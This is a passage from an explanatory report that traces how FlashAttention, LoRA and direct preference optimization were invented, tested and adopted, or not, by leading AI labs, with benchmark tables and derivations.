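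A lab can check this with little compute by running the same inputs through both programs, then comparing the outputs and run times. In the paper's full training runs, GPT-2 small reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 18.2 with FlashAttention and with both baseline programs, which is consistent with the proof.

| Training run on eight A100 chips | Baseline | With FlashAttention |
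|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, 512 tokens | NVIDIA's record-setting code: 20.0 minutes | 17.4 minutes |
| GPT-2 small, 1,024 tokens | Hugging Face: 9.5 days; Megatron-LM: 4.7 days | 2.7 days |
| GPT-2 medium, 1,024 tokens | Hugging Face: 21.0 days; Megatron-LM: 11.5 days | 6.9 days |

A leading lab would already have used something faster than Hugging Face's popular library, so the threefold speed-up over that library is a poor guide to what such a lab stood to gain. NVIDIA's Megatron-LM is a better comparison. The speed-up over it was about 1.7-fold, but that figure also comes from small models. If every layer attends to the whole text, attention requires about n/(6w) times as many multiplications as the rest of the layer, where n is the number of tokens and w is the length of each token's vector. That ratio is 22% for GPT-2 small at 1,024 tokens, 3% for a model as wide as GPT-3 at 2,048 tokens,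 and 44% for the same wide model at 32,768 tokens. Memory traffic makes attention's share of the running time larger than these figures, but a lab with a very large model still had much more to gain on long texts than on short ones.

The memory results support the same conclusion. On an A100 with 40 gigabytes, PyTorch's standard attention ran out of memory beyond 4,096 tokens in the main benchmark, while FlashAttention handled 65,536. FlashAttention's memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. Dao and colleagues also trained GPT-2 small on texts of 4,096 tokens in 3.6 days, less time than Megatron-LM took with 1,024, and perplexity fell from 18.2 to 17.5.

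### What NVIDIA and Google had already published

Other people had published the main parts of FlashAttention before 2022. In *Online normalizer calculation for softmax* (2018), Milakov and Gimelshein gave the same rule for updating the largest score and the sum in a single pass. Both worked at NVIDIA and were trying to speed up the softmax that models use to choose the next word. Their rule cut the memory accesses per number from four to three and made the softmax up to 1.3 times faster. They noted that memory still limited the speed and that merging the softmax with the layer before it would avoid another round trip to memory, but called this "more challenging". FlashAttention does this kind of merging for attention.

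OpenAI had recomputed attention matrices during training to save memory, a method it described in its 2019 paper on sparse Transformers, which compute only some of the attention scores. The paper also introduced specialised attention kernels (programs that run on the graphics chip).

The closest precursor came from Google. Rabe and Staats (2021), in *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory*, processed queries and keys in blocks, kept track of the largest score and recomputed intermediate results in the backward pass. At 16,384 tokens, their program cut the extra memory from 1 gigabyte to 17 megabytes when running a model, and from 2 gigabytes to 64 megabytes when computing gradients. However, it was about 13% slower than standard attention when running a model and about 35% slower when computing gradients.

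Rabe and Staats wrote that the community seemed to have "simply overlooked" their trick of postponing the softmax's division to the end. They learned only after publishing a draft that a 2019 paper by Jang and colleagues had already done this. Since two Google researchers considered the trick overlooked, Google's models probably did not routinely use it.

Dao and colleagues discussed the algorithm with Rabe and Staats and set out how theirs differed:

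- Rabe and Staats tried to reduce the most memory in use at any moment, while FlashAttention reduces the number of times data moves. Less traffic also means less memory in use, but the reverse doesn't hold.
- Google's version kept a temporary output for every block of keys and combined them at the end. FlashAttention updates a single output.
- Google's version recomputed each block's temporary output in the backward pass. FlashAttention uses the formula for Dᵢ and recomputes only the weights.

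FlashAttention also performs the whole forward computation in one kernel, so intermediate results stay in fast memory. Dao and colleagues started from the code of an NVIDIA kernel called FMHA, and they thank its developer, Young-Jun Ko, for explaining how it worked. They focused on reducing memory traffic, worked out the algebra this required and wrote a program fast enough to show that the approach worked. This was a substantial contribution because it made a method that had increased running time reduce it instead.

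Google had less use for this advance than labs that trained on NVIDIA chips, because it trains its models on its own chips, called TPUs. In a later revision of their paper, Rabe and Staats credited Dao and colleagues with the speed-up on graphics chips. They said one reason they had not seen it themselves was that standard attention already made balanced use of a TPU's arithmetic and memory bandwidth.

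### Who adopted it

Meta used part of FlashAttention within nine months of its publication. The LLaMA paper of February 2023 says that Meta's attention code was inspired by Rabe and Staats's method and used the backward pass from Dao and colleagues. The first method came from a leading lab and the second from outside. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) counts both methods among the 36 innovations he traced in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

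In March 2023, PyTorch 2.0, the most widely used software for training models, made FlashAttention available through its standard attention function. A lab could then adopt the method by changing a line or two of code. Dao also lists Hugging Face's libraries, Microsoft's DeepSpeed, NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and MosaicML's Composer among the software that includes it. But FlashAttention's presence in PyTorch doesn't prove that any particular lab used it, because large labs often write their own kernels.

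OpenAI stated in its August 2025 model card that both gpt-oss models used "the Flash Attention algorithms" to reduce memory use and speed up training. It trained them on NVIDIA H100 chips with kernels written in Triton, OpenAI's own programming language, so it used the published algorithm but not necessarily Dao's code.

The card came out 38 months after FlashAttention, but OpenAI knew the method much earlier. In *FlashAttention-2* (2023), Dao thanks Phil Tillet for implementing FlashAttention in Triton. Tillet created Triton and worked at OpenAI, so at least one employee had rebuilt the method by July 2023. He also helped improve it. Dao credits him with the ideas of reversing the order of the two loops over blocks and dividing one text's queries among many processors, both of which the new version uses.

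### Did a lab have a private equivalent?

Neither Dao nor anyone at a leading lab seems to have said publicly whether a lab had its own version before May 2022. When Dao appeared on the Latent Space podcast in July 2023, the host said that "everybody's using this". The remark conveys how popular the method had become, but not which labs used it or what they had used before.

OpenAI is the lab most likely to have used FlashAttention's method before it was published. It trained on NVIDIA chips, had engineers who wrote attention kernels, and had used recomputation since 2019. NVIDIA had also published its softmax rule, so a capable engineer could have combined these techniques.

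Public code suggests that nobody had already built an equivalent of FlashAttention. When Dao's team began, FMHA was the fastest attention program they knew of, and almost all entries on NVIDIA chips in the BERT category of MLPerf, an industry speed contest, used it. But FMHA wrote the attention weights to main memory during training and handled at most 512 tokens. OpenAI's public sparse attention program wasn't equivalent either. In one benchmark at 4,096 tokens, it took 39.2 milliseconds for a forward and backward pass, against 37.5 for FlashAttention, even though it computed only a fraction of the scores. The OpenAI comparison is weaker evidence, since OpenAI may have had better code internally by 2022.

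Together AI (2026), which Dao joined in 2023, recalls a consensus in 2022 that experts had already optimised attention and that "there wasn't much left to gain". The company has an interest in telling this story, but the consensus was nearly right for short texts. FlashAttention was only 5% faster than FMHA at 512 tokens and 4% slower at 128. A lab that tested its attention code mainly on short texts could easily have missed the room for improvement.

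By the spring of 2023, the labs must have had a way to avoid building the full table of attention scores. One head's table takes 2.1 gigabytes at 32,768 tokens, the limit of OpenAI's long-text version of GPT-4, and 20 gigabytes at the 100,000 tokens that Anthropic's Claude could handle. The labs may have used FlashAttention, Google's method, sparse attention or a simpler program that handles a few queries at a time. All of these were public by then, so the models' ability to handle long texts isn't evidence of a secret invention.

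FlashAttention was only partly new to Google, whose researchers had already solved the memory problem themselves. The speed-up also mattered less on Google's chips. OpenAI more likely adopted the method after publication than used it beforehand, because it suited OpenAI's hardware and one of the company's engineers rebuilt the published version. However, OpenAI hasn't said what gpt-oss's predecessors used. Anthropic has disclosed too little about its training to support a guess either way.

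### Later versions and the label "outside"

FlashAttention has to change with each generation of chips. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the second version used only 35% of the H100's top speed. The H100 can do 989 trillion matrix-multiplication operations per second but only 3.9 trillion exponentials. With vectors of 128 numbers, attention needs 512 matrix-multiplication operations for each exponential, so the exponentials take about half as long as the matrix multiplications. Version 3 has one group of processor threads compute exponentials while another does matrix multiplications. It ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as version 2 in the forward pass and reached up to 75% of the chip's top speed.

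FlashAttention-3 also offers an 8-bit mode, which is faster but rounds the inputs more coarsely, so adopting it might affect a model's quality. By then, NVIDIA's cuDNN library also included a strong attention program. On long texts, FlashAttention-3 was faster than NVIDIA's program in 16-bit mode but slower in some 8-bit tests, including those with 128-number vectors where each token attends only to earlier ones, as in a language model. A lab could therefore get similar speed directly from its chip supplier.

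NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, worsened the imbalance because they multiply about twice as fast but gained less speed on exponentials. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), FlashAttention-4 replaces calls to the chip's exponential unit with polynomial approximations and no longer corrects the running sums after every block. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) go further and subtract a fixed number instead of the running maximum where they can. Their draft reports an average gain of 7.3% over FlashAttention-4, though their forward pass is 1.5% slower when each token attends only to earlier ones.

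These later versions came from a much wider group than the first. Version 3 had six authors, who worked at Colfax Research, Meta, NVIDIA, Georgia Tech, Princeton and Together AI. Dao's *Publications* lists three of them, Jay Shah, Vijay Thakkar and Dao himself, among the six authors for FlashAttention-4. Stashuk and Yu work at Meta, and Shah is at Colfax.

The 2022 method was clearly an outside technique, even though it started from NVIDIA's code and its inventors talked to Google's researchers. The label fits the later versions less well. Version 3 was a joint project of universities, start-ups, NVIDIA and Meta. NVIDIA isn't a leading lab, but it supplies most of them and knows its chips better than any university does. Meta's employees helped write version 3, so Meta's use of it doesn't count as adopting an outside technique. Use by OpenAI or Anthropic could count, although the method would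 come partly from their chip supplier and a competitor.

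## How did LoRA spread, and was Microsoft an outsider?

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the computing resources needed to fine-tune a model by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. A team of eight at Microsoft published it in June 2021. Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and could work directly with GPT-3, so it was less clearly an outsider than the Shenzhen company behind rotary embeddings or the Stanford group behind FlashAttention.

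LoRA came out of an attempt to put GPT-3 into Microsoft's products. Edward Hu, one of the inventors, told Sinha in *Perspectives in AI* that GPT-3 wasn't good enough for a product without fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning it was painful. A run needed at least 96 NVIDIA V100 chips, each saved copy took up a terabyte, and switching between customised models took about a minute.

### How low-rank adaptation works

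Full fine-tuning replaces each weight matrix W in the model with W + ΔW, and training can change every number in ΔW. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze W and required ΔW to be the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA.

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer chooses a small rank r, and the constant α scales the update. Training adjusts only A and B.

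GPT-3's attention matrices are 12,288 by 12,288, so a full update to one of them contains about 151 million numbers. At rank 4, LoRA's matrices B and A contain 49,152 numbers each, so training adjusts 98,304 numbers, 1,536 times fewer.

When the model applies this add-on to a vector, A reduces the vector's 12,288 numbers to four, and B turns those four back into 12,288. The update therefore depends on only four features of its input. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that a model already trained on a large amount of text needs only a few such adjustments to learn a narrow task.

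They filled A with random numbers and B with zeros. The product BA is then zero, so training starts from the original model. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change, because each one's gradient is zero when the other is zero.

A rank-4 update to the query and value matrices in all of GPT-3's 96 layers has about 19 million trained parameters. It takes up about 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for a full copy of the model.

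The add-on need not slow the finished model down. Leaving out the constant, Wx + BAx = (W + BA)x for any input x, so the developer can compute W + BA once and store it in place of W. The merged matrix is the same size as W, so the model does the same amount of arithmetic as before. To change tasks, the developer subtracts BA and adds the product of another pair of matrices.

A merged model can do only one task at a time, which is awkward for a company that serves many customers at once. The company can instead keep W unmerged and apply each customer's A and B separately, which takes a little extra computation per token.

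### Quality and savings on GPT-3

On three tasks, Hu and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning and with several methods that train fewer parameters. In WikiSQL, the model turns questions into database queries, and in MultiNLI, it determines whether one sentence follows from another. In SAMSum, it summarizes chat conversations, and the researchers scored these summaries by their word overlap with human ones.

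| Method | Trained parameters | WikiSQL | MultiNLI | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 175 billion | 73.8 | 89.5 | 52.0 |
| LoRA, smaller | 4.7 million | 73.4 | 91.7 | 53.8 |
| LoRA, larger | 37.7 million | 74.0 | 91.6 | 53.4 |
| Adapter layers | 40.1 million | 73.2 | 91.5 | 53.2 |
| Bias terms only | 14.2 million | 71.3 | 91.0 | 51.3 |
| Prefix tuning (all layers) | 20.2 million | 70.1 | 89.5 | 50.8 |

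On WikiSQL, the differences between LoRA and full fine-tuning are within the usual variation of about 0.5 points. LoRA scored higher on the other two tasks, but the MultiNLI result is somewhat doubtful. Training only the bias terms (constants that some layers add to their output) also beat full fine-tuning there, which suggests that the full fine-tuning run could have been better.

Rank hardly affected accuracy on WikiSQL, which was 73.4% at rank 1, 73.8% at rank 8 and 73.5% at rank 64 with updates to the query and value matrices. But the tasks tested were narrow and in a language that GPT-3 already knew well. Hu and colleagues did not expect a small rank to work for every task, and gave the example of one in a different language from the pre-training text.

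LoRA cut memory use during training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, because the usual training algorithm stores extra numbers for every parameter it adjusts, and LoRA adjusts very few. Memory use fell no further because the frozen model still has to be kept in memory. Each chip processed 43.1 tokens per second instead of 32.5, which cut the time per token by about a quarter. Storing 100 customised versions of GPT-3 took about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. Hu told Sinha that the number of chips needed fell from 96 to 24.

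### What Google and Facebook already had

Google researchers, with Neil Houlsby as first author, had published adapter layers in 2019. An adapter is a small network that developers insert into each layer of a frozen model. One matrix shrinks the token's vector, a nonlinear function changes the result, and another matrix expands it again. LoRA has the same narrow middle. But because of the nonlinear function, developers can't merge an adapter into the model's existing matrices, so the chip has to run it after the layer's other steps.

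This delay is small for large batches of text but noticeable for single requests. When Hu and colleagues tested GPT-2 medium with 32 texts of 512 tokens each, Google's adapters added 3% to the running time. With a single text of 128 tokens, the adapters added 30%, raising the time from 19.8 to 25.8 milliseconds. A chatbot or writing assistant that has to answer one user quickly is closer to the second case.

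In 2020, Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues at Facebook found that pre-trained language models could learn new tasks well even when training could change their parameters only within a small, randomly chosen subspace. This suggested that a low-rank update might be enough to adapt a model, and Hu and colleagues cite it as their inspiration for LoRA. They knew of no earlier work that had adapted a frozen model with such an update.

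A Google engineer in 2020 could have reached LoRA by removing the nonlinear function from an adapter and running the rest beside the existing matrix instead of after it. This small change is useful mainly because it lets the added weights be merged into the existing matrix. Someone who had never tried to serve a very large model to users who expected fast responses had less reason to look for it.

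### The case for and against calling it an inflow

In June 2021, Microsoft was adapting GPT-3, which belonged to OpenAI. Microsoft's largest published language model had 17 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as GPT-3. All eight inventors listed Microsoft as their employer on the LoRA paper, and none listed OpenAI. On this reading, LoRA is an outside technique.

However, Microsoft was hardly a typical outsider. Its researchers could fine-tune GPT-3's weights, which no university could do, and they had the chips to run the experiments. Near Horizon's *Edward Hu on Inventing LoRA, MuTransfer & The Compute Revolution* places the invention at Microsoft "while collaborating with OpenAI", so OpenAI's staff may have heard of it before publication. Microsoft was also not far behind in building its own models. Four months after the LoRA paper, it and NVIDIA announced a language model with 530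 billion parameters, three times the size of GPT-3.

Hu and colleagues did not need access to GPT-3 to show that LoRA worked, since they also tested it on models that anyone could download. On a standard set of eight language-understanding tasks, the small version of RoBERTa averaged 87.2 with LoRA and 86.4 with full fine-tuning, although LoRA trained only 0.3 million parameters and full fine-tuning trained 125 million. A university group could have produced that result, but it could also fine-tune all of RoBERTa without much trouble, so it had little reason to look for an alternative. Access to GPT-3 mattered because fully fine-tuning a model that large was expensive enough to make an alternative worth finding.

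LoRA therefore meets the definition of an outside technique, but it is weak evidence of what groups far from the frontier can find. Whether Microsoft counts as an outsider also depends on the adopter. Microsoft was a competitor to Google, and the paper was the obvious way for Google to learn of the method. Adoption by OpenAI would look more like a transfer between partners.

If there was such a transfer, it was slow to reach OpenAI's customers. In 2023, Raza Habib, who runs the start-up Humanloop, and 20 other developers met Sam Altman. Habib published his notes as *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman*, then took them down at OpenAI's request. According to a surviving copy, OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not yet use efficient methods such as adapters or LoRA, so it took a lot of compute to run.

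This is second-hand evidence, and the mention of LoRA may be Habib's wording rather than Altman's. The removal doesn't settle whether the notes were accurate, since a company can object to true statements being published. The notes also concern a service for customers, so OpenAI's researchers may have been using LoRA in their own experiments. Still, if Habib understood Altman correctly, OpenAI had gone about two years without using its partner's published method in the product that most obviously needed it. OpenAI later charged customers for training and using fine-tuned models but not for storing them. This would make sense if each customer's version were a small LoRA file, though OpenAI could also have absorbed the cost of storage.

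### "Underexploited inside Google"

The evidence about Google is more direct. In early April 2023, Luke Sernau, a senior engineer there, circulated a memo arguing that open-source developers were overtaking both Google and OpenAI. It leaked a month later, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Daniel (2023) named Sernau as the memo's author in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory*.

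LoRA spread very quickly that spring. Meta's LLaMA weights leaked at the beginning of March. On 13 March, Stanford released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, and the developer Eric Wang showed how to do the same training with LoRA in a few hours on one consumer graphics card. Sernau estimated that a LoRA update cost about $100 for the most popular model sizes. People could also share their updates without sharing Meta's weights, which they had no right to distribute. LoRA was already popular with hobbyists who adapted image generators to particular characters and styles.

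He also pointed out that LoRA updates can accumulate. The sum of two rank-4 updates can have a rank of up to 8, and the sum of many contributors' updates can have too high a rank for any single pair of thin matrices to express. He hoped developers could keep improving a model this way without ever paying for a full training run.

Twenty-two months after Microsoft's paper, Sernau wrote that LoRA was "underexploited inside Google", even though it bore directly on some of the company's most ambitious projects. Documents from inside a leading lab rarely contain complaints that the lab is neglecting a specific public technique. If Sernau was right, a lack of ideas doesn't explain why Google made little use of LoRA, since the company had invented adapters and at least one of its senior engineers understood the method.

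But "underexploited" is weaker than "unused", and some teams at Google may have been using LoRA at the time. One engineer at a company that large can't know what every group is doing. Sernau was also trying to persuade his colleagues to learn from open-source developers, which gave him a reason to stress what Google was missing. Patel and Ahmad noted that the memo was one employee's opinion and said that they disagreed with it, as did the other researchers they had asked.

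Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also rejected the memo's conclusions. In The Verge's *Inside Google’s big AI shuffle* (2023), he said he thought the memo was real, but he had not read it in detail and "wouldn't take it too seriously". He was responding to the broad claim that Google had no lasting advantage and did not discuss LoRA, so the interview is not evidence for or against Sernau's remark about it.

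Google may also have had good reasons to use LoRA sparingly. The method helps most when chips are scarce or when a company needs many versions of one model, and Google had plenty of chips. LoRA updates also fit only the model they were trained for. Willison (2023) observed in *Leaked Google document* that training a new model from scratch invalidates earlier LoRA work. This is a serious drawback for a lab that regularly replaces its base model, but it matters little to a hobbyist working with leaked weights.

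### Where companies use it

Microsoft, which invented LoRA, has made the clearest statement of its commercial use. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* says that the company uses LoRA to fine-tune models, and a December 2025 version of the documentation for its Azure OpenAI service adds that this makes training "faster and more affordable than other techniques". Microsoft therefore applies LoRA to models that OpenAI built. This doesn't count as inflow, because Microsoft is using its own method, and it doesn't show what OpenAI does on its own servers.

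Google's cloud service lets customers choose an adapter size when they fine-tune Gemini, which implies that the service trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. This is a change from the neglect that Sernau described. The add-on may be LoRA or a descendant of Google's own adapters.

Apple uses LoRA on its devices, according to Willison in *14 items tagged “fine-tuning”*. Its on-device language model has about three billion parameters, and Apple trains a separate LoRA add-on for each of several tasks. A phone has room for one such model and a set of small add-ons, but not a full copy of the model for each task. Apple was not a leading lab in language models, so this case doesn't meet the definition of inflow used here either.

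Academic interest grew just as fast. In *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models*, Mao, Ge and colleagues (2024) described the literature as growing exponentially. They sorted it into variants that improve quality, methods for combining several add-ons, more efficient versions, and uses that protect private data.

All of this concerns customised versions of models, so it doesn't show whether Google, OpenAI or Anthropic has used LoRA to train the main model it offers to everyone. That depends partly on whether LoRA can match full fine-tuning on the larger, more varied datasets used in such training.

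### When it matches full fine-tuning

Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, tested LoRA on programming and mathematics, both by training on about 100,000 pairs of prompts and answers and by continuing pre-training on about 20 billion tokens. Models trained with LoRA generally learned less of the new material than fully fine-tuned models did, but they also lost less of what they could do before.

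In September 2025, *LoRA Without Regret* reported more favourable results. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the work on PPO, wrote it with colleagues at his new company, Thinking Machines. They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, varied the rank from 1 to 512, and searched for the best learning rate (the size of each training step) in every setting. On small and medium-sized datasets for instruction-following and reasoning, high-rank LoRA learned as fast as full fine-tuning and ended at about the same loss.

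The match depended on several conditions:

- **Enough capacity.** When a dataset held more information than the add-on could absorb, learning slowed down, and it did so earlier at lower ranks.
- **The right matrices.** Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention matrices. Schulman's team found that this worked much less well than adapting the other part of each layer, which holds most of the parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, attention-only LoRA with 250 million trained parameters did worse than LoRA on the other part with 240 million.
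- **A higher learning rate.** The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning.
- **Moderate batches.** In some tests, LoRA lost more than full fine-tuning did when each training step used many examples, and a higher rank did not help. Both methods did best with small batches, so this may seldom matter.

Given the learning-rate result, an engineer who swapped LoRA into an existing fine-tuning program without changing the other settings would have trained it at about a tenth of the best learning rate, and might well have concluded that LoRA didn't work.

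In Schulman's reinforcement learning tests on mathematics problems, LoRA matched the peak performance of full fine-tuning, within the noise, even at rank 1. This is because a single reward at the end of a long answer carries very little information. If each reward carries one bit, training on 10,000 problems with 32 answers each provides at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 add-on for Llama 3.1 8B has about three million parameters.

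LoRA also needs less computation per training step. For a matrix with N rows and N columns, full fine-tuning takes 3N² multiplications per token: N² to compute the output, N² to pass the gradient back to earlier layers and N² to work out how W should change. LoRA skips the last of these and adds 6Nr for the two thin matrices. The ratio is

(2N² + 6Nr) / 3N² = 2/3 + 2r/N.

This is almost exactly two thirds at rank 4 on GPT-3's matrices and about 79% at rank 256 on a matrix 4,096 numbers wide. The high ranks that large datasets require therefore reduce the saving.

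Thinking Machines sells a fine-tuning service based on LoRA, so it had an interest in the result, but at least one outside group has repeated part of the work. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* reports that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with little training data, and that LoRA's best learning rate was again about ten times higher. Both sets of reinforcement-learning experiments used models far smaller than those of the leading labs. A leading lab would also save less than a third of the computation, because reinforcement learning uses much of it to generate answers, and LoRA doesn't reduce that part.

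## Did direct preference optimization replace what the leading labs were using?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's choices between answers, then use it to train the language model with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the same choices without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

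Six researchers at Stanford released DPO on 29 May 2023 (date from Lambert, 2024, *Life after DPO*). Within 14 months, Meta had used it instead of PPO for its largest model. OpenAI later offered it to customers, but there is no clear public evidence that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic trained a flagship model with it.

### From the RLHF objective to a single loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the RLHF objective, the average over the model's answers of

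r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The average of the logarithm is called the KL divergence, and it measures how far π has moved from its frozen copy π_ref. PPO looks for the best π by trial and error, but earlier researchers had worked out an exact formula for it.

To find it, divide the objective by −β. The task is then to minimize the average of

log[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β))].

If the denominator were a probability distribution, this average would also be a KL divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same. The denominator becomes a distribution when divided by its sum over all possible answers:

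Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

Z(x) doesn't depend on π, so this division doesn't change which π is best. The optimal model is therefore

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

This multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. The formula is of little direct use, because nobody can add up Z(x) over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around and solved for the reward:

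r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

RLHF already assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. What remains contains only probabilities that a program can compute. The final step is to put the model in training, π, in the place of π* and make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the loss is

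−log σ(β log[π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)] − β log[π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x)]).

Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-ratios are +2 for the preferred answer and −1 for the other. The model is about 7.4 times as likely as its frozen copy to write the preferred answer and about 0.37 times as likely to write the other. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. The implied probability that people prefer the first answer is σ(0.3) ≈ 0.574, and the loss is about 0.554. At the start of training, both log-ratios are zero, so the probability is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.693.

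Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of this adjustment is proportional to the probability the model assigns to the wrong choice, here 1 − 0.574 = 0.426, so pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that models could degenerate without this weighting.

A DPO run needs two large networks, the model and a frozen copy of it, while a full RLHF run can need four. DPO also doesn't have to generate answers during training. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert writes the DPO loss in four lines of code.

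A drawback of this simplicity is that the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 also give a margin of 0.3 and a loss of 0.554, even though the model has become less likely to write either answer. The lost probability moves to other answers, which may include ones that nobody has rated.

### Promising tests on small models

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks.

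| Task | Model | Result with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a film review in a positive tone | GPT-2 large, 774 million parameters | Higher reward than PPO at every distance from the starting model |
| Summarize a Reddit post | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | Beat human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO |
| Answer one message from a user | Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | About as good as choosing the best of 128 answers with a reward model |

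The review task was the most controlled, because a program that classifies tone supplied the true reward. DPO did better than PPO even when PPO could use that reward directly. GPT-4 judged the summaries. People who compared summaries from the two methods preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4's choices matched people's about as often as people agreed with each other, so it was a reasonable judge for this task.

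DPO also performed better than PPO on unfamiliar text. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the human-written ones 36% of the time, compared with 26% for the PPO model's.

The dialogue result is weaker evidence because it doesn't show how DPO would have performed against a well-tuned PPO run. Rafailov and colleagues tried a public model that other developers had trained with PPO, but couldn't get it to outperform the untuned Pythia model. They sensibly used the best of 128 answers as a rough substitute for PPO instead.

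All these models were small for 2023. GPT-3, already three years old, was almost 30 times the size of GPT-J. Rafailov and colleagues left testing DPO on much larger models to future work. The paper gave a leading lab with a working PPO system reason to test DPO, but not enough evidence to switch to it.

### Meta switched, and OpenAI sold it as a service

DPO first helped groups that couldn't get PPO to work. Lambert recalls that in May 2023 many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in open-source software, and that most supposedly aligned models had only learned from example answers. People didn't find the right data and settings for DPO until the autumn. Two open-weight models, Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, then showed that it worked, and many others followed. Lambert helped build both models, so he has first-hand knowledge but also some reason to stress their importance.

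*Outstanding research without massive compute*, an early commentary, named Mixtral, from the French start-up Mistral, as a top-performing model that used DPO. It also said that the Stanford researchers seemed to have replaced RLHF with "something simpler and more elegant". This was premature as a description of the leading labs, which had not said they were replacing RLHF.

Meta provides the best-documented case. It had used PPO for Llama 2 in 2023. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta also tried PPO for Llama 3, but found that DPO took less compute for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following tests. The largest Llama 3 model had 405 billion parameters, so Meta's work also showed that DPO could work at that scale, which the Stanford paper had left open. Meta reported the comparison with PPO in a single sentence without figures, so outsiders can't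 tell how large the difference was or how much effort Meta put into tuning PPO.

Meta's version differed from the original in several ways:

- It ran six rounds of fine-tuning. In each round, people compared answers from the latest models, and DPO trained mainly on the newest comparisons.
- It left formatting tokens, such as the one that ends an answer, out of the loss. These appear in both answers of a pair, so DPO was pushing their probability up and down at once, and models sometimes repeated themselves or stopped abruptly.
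- It added a second term to the loss, with a weight of 0.2, that directly rewards the model for giving the preferred answer a high probability. This counters the problem of both probabilities falling together.

For Llama 3, Meta dropped PPO and its value model but kept the reward model, another large part of RLHF. It trained the reward model on all its preference data and used it to choose the best of 10 to 30 candidate answers to each prompt, then fine-tuned Llama 3 on those answers before running DPO.

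Meta's use of direct preference optimization is a clear case of a leading lab adopting an outside technique, if Meta was a leading lab in July 2024. It had a stronger claim to that status than a year earlier, since it reported results comparable to GPT-4's on many tasks.

In December 2024, about 19 months after the paper, OpenAI (2024) announced Preference Fine-Tuning, which lets customers adapt GPT-4o with pairs of better and worse answers, and said the service uses DPO. One early customer, which builds an assistant for financial analysts, reported that accuracy on its own test rose from 75% to over 80%. Microsoft also offered DPO for GPT-4o through Azure.

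The announcement proves that OpenAI knew DPO, had built a working version and thought it useful to customers, but it doesn't mention how OpenAI trained GPT-4o. DPO is well suited to a customer who has a few thousand preference pairs and wants a cheap, predictable training job. OpenAI had run PPO for years, could pay people to compare newly generated answers and could spread the cost of a complicated system over millions of users. It could easily have recommended DPO to customers while using something else for GPT-4o.

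According to OpenAI's customer guide, *Direct preference optimization*, the service is closed to new users, and eligible existing users can start training jobs only until 6 January 2027. OpenAI is winding down its whole fine-tuning platform, so the closure does not reflect a judgment about DPO.

### Is DPO as good as PPO?

Three studies from the spring of 2024 suggested that a lab with a good PPO system had reason to keep it. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) made the simplest comparison, training models with both methods on the same data, with up to 60,908 examples. On average, PPO scored 1.3 points higher on reasoning, 2.9 on coding and 2.3 on safety, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. These differences are small enough that a group with few chips could reasonably choose DPO, though a company whose product competes on quality might well pay for PPO.

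Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, made a stronger case against DPO in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* They proved that every solution PPO can reach also minimizes the DPO loss, but so do other solutions, some of them bad.

In their example, the frozen copy gives two answers a probability of 50% each and never gives a third. People have compared only the first two and prefer the first. DPO's loss reaches its minimum once the second answer's probability is zero, however the remaining probability is split between the other two. A model that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the unrated third answer 90% of the time therefore minimizes the loss. PPO can't produce this model, because its penalty becomes infinite for an answer that the frozen copy never gives.

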